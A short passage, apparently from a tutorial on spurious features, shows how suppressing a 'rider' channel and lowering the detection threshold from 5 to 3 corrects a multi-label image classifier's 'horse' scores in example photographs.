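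In a multi-label classifier, the developer can leave the "person" score unchanged by suppressing the rider channel only when computing the "horse" score. In B this lowers the jumping photograph's "horse" score to 4.4, below the threshold of 5, so the corrected model would miss a horse that it used to find. Suppression removes the rider's contribution but adds no evidence from the horse, so the developer also has to lower the threshold. At a threshold of 3, B would recognise the horse with the rider (4.4) and alone in a field (4.0), and would no longer report a horse when the rider stands by the hurdle (0.4).
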